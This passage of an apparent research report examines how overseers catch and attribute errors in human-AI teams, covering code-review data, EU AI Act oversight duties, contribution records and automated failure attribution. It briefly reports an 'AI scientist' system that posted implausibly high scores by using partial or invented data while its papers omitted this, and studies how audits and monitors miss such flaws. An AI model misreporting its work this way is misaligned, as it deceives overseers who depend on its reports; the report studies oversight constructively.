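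High workload appears to make people worse at catching a machine's errors. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected fewer failures when they were busier, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This difference is worrying for radiologists, because a bleed that the software misses, unlike a false alarm, comes with no mark to examine.

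Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the three displays about equally throughout the experiment. The researchers took this as evidence that people by default trust or distrust a system as a whole. As with one faulty agent among four, someone who knew which display was least reliable could catch more errors by concentrating on it. Equal attention may be reasonable for someone who doesn't yet know which display that is, and an overseer who ignored the most reliable display would not notice if it became less reliable.

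Workload might also explain why loafing appeared in some inspection experiments and not in others. Cymek notes that second inspectors made much less effort when they had other tasks, but not reliably when inspection was their only job. She also cites research in which people with a technological partner reduced their effort more when their workload was high. But the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot still found fewer defects, even though they had only one task. The experiments also differed in their partners and materials, so a proper test would give people the same inspection task with and without other work.

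Recent experiments suggest that even one AI agent can produce more than people manage to follow. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they reviewed a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, even though they could see what the agent had done.

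Supervision itself can use up attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people overseeing an agent on websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. Supervising the agent increased participants' mental load and narrowed their attention, making them less aware of the manipulative designs. Participants wanted to leave routine steps to the agent but make the consequential decisions themselves. That would leave them less to check, provided the agent recognised the consequential decisions and stopped to ask.

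Participants in these two studies each followed a single agent. An overseer of several agents must also decide which one to look at, as people did with the three displays in the 2019 study. Logs of what overseers open could show whether they look most at the agents that err most, but the circuit-board experiment suggests that people take in less than such logs would indicate.

Research on ordinary work may better show how people decide what to check. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), researchers watched experienced developers supervise their usual AI agents on their own programming tasks and asked them to diagram how they did it. Comparing the diagrams with what the developers did can reveal when their habits differ from their accounts of them. But a single 90-minute session cannot show whether a developer checks less after months in which the agents have made few errors.

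## What do managers, reviewers and regulators look at in practice?

A company's own records can show how checking changes over months. Software companies have the most detailed records because their tools store every proposed change, who submitted it and who approved it. These records show a lot about reviewers' habits and some of what managers choose to count, but very little about what managers open and read.

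### A company that set out to double its output

Developers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a set of changes that colleagues can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The officer, an outside overseer, measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. This number measures joint output, because each merged pull request combines what the developer asked for, what the AI wrote and whatever either of them corrected.

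In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025.

| Measure | Change | What it shows about the developer | What it shows about the AI | What it shows about the pair |
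|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 to 44.3 | How much went out under their name | Little, since other things changed too | How much the two produced |
| Share merged | 91% to 85% | Little | Little | How often the company accepted their combined work |
| Share that undo an earlier change | Slightly lower | Who undid a change | Nothing | A rough sign of faults that got through |
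| Share labelled as AI-authored | Near zero to about 90% | Little | How widely developers used it | Nothing about quality |
| Share that another person reviewed | 89% to 68% | Nothing | Nothing | How much of their work a second person saw |

Even the first row overstates what the AI contributed. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. They estimated that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The true figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

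Reverts, the pull requests that undo earlier changes, are easy to misread because each one counts towards whoever opened it, who may be a colleague fixing someone else's mistake. Pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this figure doesn't show how often colleagues undid something the AI had written.

Reverts can also fall as a share of pull requests while their number rises. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, the researchers' model implies that each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. A manager who tracked only the share would see it fall by about a fifth, even though there were more reverts.

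The closest measure to an error rate by author comes from a test of what developers did in the week after a merge. After an AI-labelled pull request, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of code for a project) and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the developers seem to have been more active in general, rather than specifically fixing more bugs. The researchers could not see which files each fix changed, so some fixes may have been unrelated to the earlier pull request. The test would also miss bugs that someone else fixed.

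### What the reviewers did

Reviewers' behaviour changed much more than these rough measures of quality. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment both before and after. These approvals are ambiguous in the same way as a radiologist's confirmation of the AI's reading.

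People did more reviewing in total than before, but the work grew faster. The company ended up with 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were therefore about 310 at the end. About 65 of these had a human comment, up from 39, and about 99 had no human review at all, up from 11. (This assumes that the percentages and the volume share a starting point, which is only roughly true.)

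The measure the chief technology officer chose showed the doubling but could not have shown this change in reviewing. He and colleagues don't report what else the company's managers looked at. Their results come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and their measures would miss faults that took months to appear.

Studies of public repositories disagree about how closely people look at AI work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. When the contributor owned little of the project's code, these pull requests got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company, AI-labelled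 pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision.

The kinds of work people give to AI probably explain some of this disagreement. Comment counts are also a poor measure of human attention unless researchers remove comments written by software, which made up about half of the total at the company.

Reviewers may pay more attention to the person than to the division of labour. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, examined 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant predictors of whether a pull request was merged, for both human and AI work. Reviewers may trust familiar names, or experienced contributors may submit better changes.

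Code reviewers usually write other code for the same product, though not the change they are reviewing. This puts them closer to the work than managers or auditors, so their habits are only indirect evidence of what managers and auditors do.

### A share of the work is not an error rate

Managers who count activity can misjudge what their teams deliver. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%.

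A manager who counted commits would conclude that output had nearly tripled, but one who counted releases would see a much smaller gain. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps in production that still depend on people. In the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not. None of these figures measures errors, since good code may go unreleased because nobody has had time to test it, and faulty code may be released on schedule.

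Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, 800 of them written by AI, and 40 of the 1,000 turn out to be faulty. The AI's changes could be faulty less often than the programmers' changes, equally often, or more often, and the AI's share would still be 80%.

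| Faulty changes that AI wrote | Faulty changes that people wrote | AI's error rate | People's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 32 | 8 | 4% | 4% |
| 38 | 2 | 4.75% | 1% |

An overseer would still have to interpret these rates with care, because people may keep the hardest changes for themselves. Merged code also excludes whatever the developer corrected or threw away before merging, so the rates would omit many of the AI's masked errors.

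There is no sign that Google or Anthropic publishes defects by author. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic reports measures of contributors' productivity, the AI's role in development, people's ability to oversee and intervene in agents' work, and the resources used. For Google, they mention only the share of code. A summary can leave things out, so this is a reason to doubt that such figures exist, but it doesn't prove that they don't. Anthropic also reports that its AI "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning the AI completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. This figure also describes how people and AI divide the work and doesn't measure who makes the mistakes.

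OpenAI comes somewhat closer, with figures on how often agents' tasks succeed and how often people had to intervene. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, an intervention doesn't show whether the person understood the code or merely saw that something had failed. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." This is one person's remark, but he directs AI agents at a company that builds them.

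Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for AI-assisted research to explain it without AI help. If nobody could, work on it would stop. The auditors would be checking the human members' understanding separately from the result, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes this a condition for continuing development.

### How repositories record what AI wrote

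To calculate separate error rates, a company would have to know which changes the AI wrote. An agent's name sometimes appears in the repository, either as the account that opened a pull request or as a co-author in a commit message. Some organisations also label AI-written changes. But when a developer accepts an autocomplete suggestion or pastes in code from a chat window, there may be no record that an AI wrote it.

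At the company He and colleagues studied, the logs of AI tool use often did not match the AI labels on pull requests. Of the 113 developers in the main analysis with no logged use of the two main AI tools, 36 had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. Of the 451 developers who appeared in the logs, 87 had submitted a labelled pull request before their first logged use. Developers may have used other tools that the logs did not cover. He and colleagues did not know how the company attached the label. The label applied to a whole pull request, so it could not be used to identify who wrote a particular faulty line.

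Researchers who want a broader picture have had to estimate authorship from the code itself. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. A national estimate can be useful even if the classifier mislabels some functions, but a manager who wants to know who wrote one faulty function needs more certainty.

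Even a perfectly accurate mark would identify only who wrote the code. If a developer gives an agent the wrong instructions and it follows them exactly, the repository records the agent as the author of the developer's mistake.

### How evaluators judge people who use AI

Managers also judge the people in these teams, and knowing that someone used AI affects that judgement. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did see them that way.

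An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that participants rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than employees who got help from other sources or none. In a hiring task where participants had an incentive to choose well, those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

Evaluators may have a sensible reason to give an employee who used AI a lower rating. If an AI did some of the work, a good result is weaker evidence of the employee's own skill. An evaluator who lowers her rating for that reason is separating the employee's contribution from the AI's, though crudely, since she is guessing how large each was.

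*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers rated engineers after reading their code. The code was identical in every condition, but reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. A discount for the AI's help alone should have been the same for everyone, so reviewers' prior beliefs about the engineers probably affected how much credit they gave.

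The size of the penalty seems to depend on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticised using AI for technical work such as coding far less than using it for social tasks. This is compatible with Acar and colleagues' result, because people can still criticise technical uses of AI, even if they do so less.

Like outside overseers, these evaluators did none of the work. But they judged people from descriptions or single pieces of work, and the reported results concern their impressions of the worker. The results don't show whether an evaluator could tell the worker's errors from the AI's, or would try to. There appears to be no field study of how managers do this when reviewing staff they have supervised for months.

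The penalty may also make the records less accurate. The Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* warns that it can lead employees to hide their use of AI. If a company relies on employees to label AI work, a manager who marks them down for using AI gives them a reason to omit the label. At a company that sets AI targets, like the one He and colleagues studied, employees might instead overstate their use of AI.

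### Separate records in radiology

Radiology departments can more easily compare the team members, because a hospital can store the AI's reading separately from the radiologist's signed report. The American College of Radiology's registry and the British teleradiology audit both relied on such records.

Both sources show what an overseer could examine, but they provide little evidence about what overseers do with it. For example, a hospital can send its results to a registry every month without anyone reading what comes back. A useful study would record whether quality leads open the cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagree, and whether they ever open cases in which the two agree, but no such study seems to exist.

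### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment, credit assessment and medical devices. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Three of its articles deal most directly with monitoring.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that people can oversee. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

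The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

None of these articles explicitly requires anyone to measure the human's errors or the accuracy of the human and the AI together. They treat the AI system as what needs monitoring and the human as a safeguard. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI reading has used a power that Article 14 protects, and the article doesn't require anyone to count how often overrides are wrong. It mentions relying too much on the AI but not dismissing its good advice. Deployers do have to report serious incidents, which would reveal some of a pair's worst failures but not its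 error rate.

The Act comes closest to requiring the tracking of individual overseers in its rules for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage). Two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The logs must identify who verified the match, but the Act does not require a record of how often each person is wrong.

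The duty concerning automation bias may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and too little on how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn radiologists against accepting the AI's readings too readily, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read each hour.

The Act's human overseer will often be a working member of the team, as this report defines one. Article 14 describes someone who can disregard the AI's output "in any particular situation", which fits the radiologist better than the quality lead. An outside overseer is more likely to help carry out the deployer's duty to monitor the system, and she could choose to do so by comparing the AI's readings with final diagnoses.

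These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, and the National Law Review reports that the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for employment or credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

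The dates in the table come from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. If the hospital's CT software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, these duties will apply to it from August 2028. There is therefore no evidence yet of how overseers behave under them.

Early preparations suggest some organisations will have logs but know little about their human overseers. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. Its writer would instead expect a named reviewer with defined authority and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs record inputs, outputs and errors, but not how people exercised oversight or who made the final decision.

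*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging system partly to comply with Article 12. When a customer reported an error, its developers could now trace what the AI had done. But the system recorded use only by customer organisation, so the company could not tell from the log who had checked a result. To identify individual users, it would have had to change how it authenticates them and logs their activity, which might have conflicted with data privacy.

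## Do records and displays of individual contributions help overseers?

Logging every message between a company's staff and its AI systems helps an overseer only if she can find and understand the relevant part of the log, and if what she learns helps her catch or correct errors she would otherwise have missed. A hospital could fail at any of these points. It might store its AI's first readings where the quality lead can't access them, or give her a file so long that she stops reading it. Or she might study the file every month and still miss the same errors as before.

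### One scientist and a team of AI agents

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, describe an unusually complete record of who did what. It contains every message from three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, where one scientist directed a team of AI agents for more than 50 active hours. The team used a synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays, to map films of nanocrystals. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and divided the work among four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. The scientist could also question any specialist directly. The experiment therefore covers a person directing AI agents, with no outside overseer.

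The team exchanged 4,794 messages. Afterwards, language models turned the transcripts into a contribution record in five steps:

1. Two model raters read each message without knowing who had sent it. They labelled its main purpose as an idea, a decision, a finding, an error correction, a question, a status report or something else.
2. Two further passes went through the messages that might contain a contribution and listed each one separately, since a long message can hold several. If only one pass found a contribution, two of three model verifiers had to confirm it. When a participant repeated someone else's idea, the credit stayed with whoever had it first.
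3. The models linked each decision to the ideas and findings behind it. They linked each correction to the wrong claim, to the message in which someone first caught the problem, and to the message that reported the fix. Two of three verifiers had to accept each link.
4. The models searched forward from each idea and correction to see whether anyone adopted the idea or repaired the fault, and whether anyone later reversed the outcome.
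5. They matched decisions to edits in the agents' files, so that a reader could follow an idea through a decision and a change of code to a result.

One of the chains concerns the smallest distance between two measurements. The team had set it to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. The specialist that chose the positions found that its program was not applying the setting and corrected it. The contribution record connects these messages, which were scattered among hundreds of others.

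### Who caught the errors

Luthra and colleagues found 392 corrections. All percentages in this table are shares of the corrections in that session.

| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Involved two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Scientist caught the error | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Lead agent caught the error | 47% | 41% | 48% |
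| Scientist caught an error that was not their own | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| Lead agent caught an error that was not its own | 18% | 25% | 22% |

The lead agent caught 176 errors and the scientist caught 57. But half of the errors the lead caught were its own, and it made far more errors than anyone else. Without self-corrections, the lead caught 88 errors and the scientist 55. They tied in the first session, and most of the gap comes from the second, when the lead had a smaller working memory and its software had to condense the earlier conversation 21 times. The specialists spent much of that session correcting what the lead said about the specialists' programs.

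Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. Making the error counts as involvement, so this figure mostly reflects how often one participant caught another's error. It doesn't mean that two participants worked on the repair. Between 32% and 41% of corrections needed no repair, because only a mistaken belief had to change.

These shares are also not detection rates, because the audit starts from corrections and so omits any error that everyone overlooked. The scientist may have caught 15% of the errors that somebody caught, but nobody knows what share of all errors that was. The scientist may also have noticed mistakes that an agent mentioned first, and would get no credit for those.

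The audit shows even less about what the scientist monitored during the sessions. Transcripts preserve what the scientist typed but not what they looked at, and the contribution record did not exist until models compiled it afterwards. The errors the scientist caught give some clues. Besides the grid, the scientist noticed that measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of crystal structure, and that some fitted orientations had no valid peak in the data behind them. Luthra and colleagues report that plots were particularly useful for catching such errors, while agents often found the cause in code and logs. The plots showed results that several agents had contributed to. In these cases, the scientist learned from the combined result that something was wrong, and individual contributions became important when the team had to find out why.

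A supervisor could use the record immediately to follow up on 12 cases in which an error required a change but nobody sent a message reporting that it had been made. Someone could check all 12 in an afternoon.

A record of contributions is less useful for naming a single author. Between 44% and 52% of all decisions, and between 52% and 62% of the scientist's own, drew on another participant's idea or evidence. If the scientist approved a bad plan that the lead agent had proposed, an accurate record would list both, and the overseer would still have to judge how responsible each was.

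### Can people agree on what the record shows?

Luthra and colleagues had two people, apparently both co-authors, label 60 messages by purpose, deliberately including some hard cases. They chose the same label for 57% of the messages. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47, which is conventionally "moderate". Each agreed with the models about as well as with the other person. If people who know the project often disagree about whether a message was an idea or a decision, an outside overseer will probably find it hard to tell too.

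They had less trouble with corrections. One annotator checked 21 complete chains, including who made, caught and fixed each error, and accepted 18. The chains matter more to an overseer than the labels do, because she would use them to attribute errors.

Two OpenAI models checked all 392 correction chains and accepted 84% and 79% of them. Their judgments are stronger evidence than the very high agreement among the audit's own raters, which were all the same Anthropic model with differently worded instructions and could easily share mistakes. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the chains that both OpenAI models accepted, the share of corrections with more than one participant hardly changed, staying between 58% and 70%.

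Individual chains are less reliable. Of the 21 chains that the human annotator checked, the annotator rejected three and one of the OpenAI models rejected two. They agreed on 16, so they can't have rejected any of the same chains. Luthra and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on totals. A laboratory that wants to know which agent makes the most mistakes can tolerate some wrong chains, but a manager who wants to reprimand an employee over one incident would have to check the messages themselves.

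### Auditing from the finished paper or from the whole record

The X-ray audit had no comparison group that saw only the final maps. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) did compare checking the final product with checking how it was made, though with a language model as the auditor. They studied two "AI scientist" systems, which devise experiments, run them and write papers about them without human help. These systems are not human-AI teams as defined here, but someone who receives their papers has the same choice of what to check.

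Luo and colleagues gave the systems a classification task in which they had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method could score at most about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, one system reported scores between 97% and 100%. Anyone who knew about the mislabelling could tell from these scores that something was wrong. The logs and code showed that the system had often used only a small part of the data it was given, or made up its own. The finished papers sometimes left this out.

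For the main comparison, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects for each of four flaws, half of which had the flaw. They told an auditing program, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, what to look for and had it answer yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code.

| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
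|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best of several results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper, finding 47% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagging 44% of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it found 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones.

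The larger gains in the table may come partly from the study's design. Luo and colleagues planted flaws that were rare or absent in the systems' own work, such as test data in training and misleading measures. They planted the first by changing the code and logs, and they mention no change to the paper. If the paper was unchanged, an auditor who read only the paper would have had nothing to find. The gains were 34.5 and 24.5 percentage points for these two planted flaws, and 15 and 16.5 for the other two. About 15 points is probably a fairer estimate of what the record adds when a system goes wrong by itself.

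Logs and code would probably help an auditor even without planted flaws, because a system that runs five experiments and reports the best one may leave the other four out of its paper. But the auditor received the logs and code together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The auditor also didn't have to work out which member of a team had erred, since each project came from one system. The result therefore supports keeping a record of the work, but provides little evidence about the extra benefit of organising it by contributor.

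An auditor with these error rates would also create a lot of work for whoever checks its flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects are flawed. With logs and code, the auditor would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so about one flag in every four or five would be correct. With papers alone, about one in nine or ten would be.

People may not improve by the same amount as a model. An experienced researcher might spot a suspicious result in a paper that a model would accept, but might also give up on a log of several thousand lines or overlook small errors in it, as people reviewing an agent's steps did in experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

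### Showing people who wrote or changed what

Designers have tried to make such records easier to read by attaching them to the finished work. For *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) built a text editor that highlights AI-written words in orange and AI-influenced words in green. Beside the text, a timeline shows the writer's edits and requests to the AI, and a summary gives the percentage of text that came from the writer and from the AI. Writers can point at an item on the timeline to see the request and the passage it affected.

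Publishers ask what percentage of a text AI wrote. Hoque and colleagues found that one set of Authors Guild guidelines limited AI-generated text to 5% without explaining how to measure it. An overseer who cares about errors would learn little from the same number. A report could be 95% human-written and have its only serious mistake in the AI-written 5%, or the reverse.

Thirteen creative writers used the editor to write a short story. It helped them keep a sense of control and ownership over the text, and they were confident it would help them tell publishers how they had used AI. These writers were working members of a team looking at records of their own work. The benefits they reported are feelings and expectations, which don't show that a writer or a human editor would find more mistakes.

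*Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to photographs. A program called Roop suggests changes to parts of an image, and the user can accept, reject or discuss them. Users can also paint over an area and describe what they want there. Afterwards, Roop lays a heat map over the picture, with warm colours where the user was more involved and cool colours where they were less involved. Users can point at a region to see its history.

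For regions where the AI suggested the edit, the program calculates a score by adding up the user's actions:

score = chat messages + previews + requests for similar options + 1 if the user rejected a suggestion + 1 if the user applied one

It then ranks the regions and colours them by rank. If a picture has only two such regions, with scores of 6 and 7, one becomes fully cool and the other fully warm, even though the user contributed almost equally to both. Any area the user painted automatically gets the warmest colour, even if the AI decided nearly everything about how it looked. Sahni and colleagues present the map as a way to start a conversation and warn against treating it as a measure of credit.

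Twenty people from a large software company edited photographs and then marked which parts they considered their own work, the AI's or shared. They saw the heat map only after marking the parts. Six of them reconsidered something they had overlooked. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's, then saw from the history that they had given specific opinions about how the buildings should look, and moved the buildings towards "shared". Another found a request about a road that they had forgotten making, but still credited the road to the AI because they had given up on correcting it and accepted a result they didn't want.

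Others accepted the record as accurate but disagreed with what it implied. One participant said the map was "very spot on of what I touched" but kept their original judgement. They had asked for cement and wreckage, and the AI had decided what these looked like. The researchers had described the colours to participants in terms of human and AI creative effort, which the score doesn't measure. Some participants may therefore have been objecting to that description.

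These participants misremembered what they had contributed less than an hour after they finished editing. A quality lead who asks a radiologist how often she overruled the AI last month is relying on much older memories. A record of the radiologist's first readings and any changes she made to them would serve the lead better.

But the participants could also correct the map, because they knew what they had been trying to do. An outside overseer who saw a warm region would not know this and might reasonably conclude that the human had designed it. Sahni and colleagues did not test how outsiders read the map. They also asked about creative credit, and no one can count the errors in a picture of zombies, because it has no correct version.

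### A lane for each participant

A heat map suits a picture that one person edits with one AI, but an overseer of many agents also needs to see who passed what to whom. *BONSAI* (Spinner, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace in which people and AI agents build applications for exploring data. The workspace records changes along with the person or agent that made them, and shows the project's history as a timeline. The human's lane is at the top, followed by a lane for each supervising agent and then groups of worker agents with a row for each.

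Solid lines connect an action to what it caused, such as an agent completing a task that another had assigned. Dashed lines indicate looser influence, such as a review. The user can view the timeline at four levels of detail:

| Level | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| 0 | The main tasks only |
| 1 | A coloured dot for each event, with an upside-down triangle for a correction |
| 2 | A card with the participant's name, a one-line summary and the time |
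| 3 | The same card with links to the conversation, the changed code or details of the agent |

This display comes closer than the others to what an overseer of several agents would want. She could look for a cluster of triangles in one agent's row and open only those events. In the X-ray sessions, for example, she would have 392 triangles to scan instead of nearly 4,800 messages. However, a triangle appears only where somebody made a correction, so an empty row may mean either that the agent made no errors or that nobody checked its work.

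Spinner and colleagues evaluated BONSAI by building two applications with it themselves. They reasonably argue that a short laboratory study could not capture difficulties that develop over weeks or months. But two projects by the system's designers can't show whether anyone else would understand the timeline or find more errors with it.

They report that in the second project they used the timeline to follow the agents' progress and stepped in when an agent got stuck. To adjust the application's appearance and behaviour, they worked from a live view of it, where they could also report faults. As in the X-ray sessions, people seem to have judged the work mainly by the combined result.

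### Testing whether people catch more errors

None of the three display studies compared people who had the record with people who didn't, and the scientist in the X-ray audit never had the finished record. Luo and colleagues made that comparison, but with a model rather than people. Evidence of the effect on human overseers therefore has to come from other experiments, in which some people see only the finished work and others also see who did what.

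Such an experiment would have to give both groups the same amount of time, or people with the record might find more errors only because they spent longer on the task. It would need visible errors as well as masked ones, since a test with only masked errors would exaggerate the record's benefit. Participants should also report who made each error and how sure they are. A record could help people correct the right member without changing how many errors they find, or it could make them more certain without making them more accurate.

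Research on simpler machines gives a reason to expect only modest help from records and displays of individual contributions. In the experiment by Walliser and others, a faulty component lowered people's trust in the other components even when people received feedback on each one.

### What the records cost

The most obvious problem is the time it takes to read the records. The participants in the X-ray sessions produced about 6.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or roughly five million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 330 hours to read them, while the experiments took a little over 50. Nobody would read every word, and much of the text may be code. But Luthra and colleagues report that the scientist, the only human present, wrote less than 1% of it, so almost all of it would be new even to the scientist.

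If models compile the record, as they did for Luthra and colleagues, the overseer has less to read but depends on another AI system. She could check a random sample of that system's work against the original messages, much as the annotators did. Reading only the corrections would be quicker, but she would miss errors that nobody caught.

Approval also takes time. BONSAI requires a person to review each new component before the main system can use it, and Spinner and colleagues found that this held up rapid development. They kept the project moving by running temporary stand-ins for the unapproved components, which suggests that busy developers will work around a control that slows them down.

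A detailed record may also reassure people more than it should. In the X-ray sessions, someone who looked up the minimum distance between measurements would have found the correct setting and the lead agent's confirmation of it, even though the program was ignoring both. A project that passes the audit by Luo and colleagues may still be flawed, since the auditor missed more than a fifth of the flawed projects even with the logs and code. An overseer who relies on the audit may check the project less carefully than she would have without it.

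Records of actions can leave out the reasons for them. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Kalinin and others, who used the instrument's events to reconstruct microscope experiments but could not fully determine why the operators had made their decisions. In the study by Sahni and colleagues, two participants described similar amounts of effort in correcting the AI's version of a road or street, but one felt that they had been "doing the heavy lifting", while the other had surrendered. The participant who surrendered had also chosen yellow boots after seeing the AI produce a yellow dress, although in the log the boots look like the human's idea alone.

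Sahni and colleagues suggest letting people attach explanations to the decisions that matter most to them, and keeping the explanations separate from the recorded events. That would help an overseer who wants to know why a radiologist overruled the AI. Collecting the explanation when the decision is made is safer, because someone who already knows the diagnosis was wrong has a reason to remember a better motive. Even then, the overseer could not verify the radiologist's account of her thinking.

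Finally, a record of an AI's mistakes also exposes the mistakes of the people who work with it. The X-ray audit attributes 21 errors to the human, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. Only one scientist took part, so their colleagues would know who made them. These errors were minor and the record was made for research. In a company, a table like this could end up in a performance review, and employees might respond by settling difficult questions by phone, where there would be no transcript.

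The writers who tested HaLLMark welcomed a record of their own work, but they expected to use it to explain themselves to publishers. They might have felt differently if an employer had been reading it. A hospital could reduce this concern by reporting errors separately for each AI system but only in total for its radiologists. The quality lead would then know whether the radiologists or the AI needed attention, but not which radiologist to retrain.

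## Can software identify which member caused an error?

An overseer without time to read millions of words of messages could use a program to look for the mistake. Researchers call this *automated failure attribution*. Like an outside overseer who arrives after the event, the program reads the log of a failed run, then names the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. Almost all the evidence comes from teams made up entirely of AI agents with complete logs, so it is much less informative about teams that include a person.

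### The decisive error

Most of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A mistaken action in a failed run is a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct one makes the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones allowed to adapt. A run may contain several decisive errors, and Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the cause.

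Suppose a hospital manager asks three AI agents what share of last year's 5,000 head scans needed a second reading. The hospital's table lists 350 second readings, so the right answer is 7%.

| Step | Agent | What it does | What happens if only this agent acts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Reports 530 second readings instead of 350 | The analyst calculates 7% |
| 2 | Analyst | Divides 530 by 5,000 and reports 10.6% | The answer is right only if the analyst also looks at the table |
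| 3 | Checker | Approves 10.6% without opening the table | The checker finds the mistake and corrects it |

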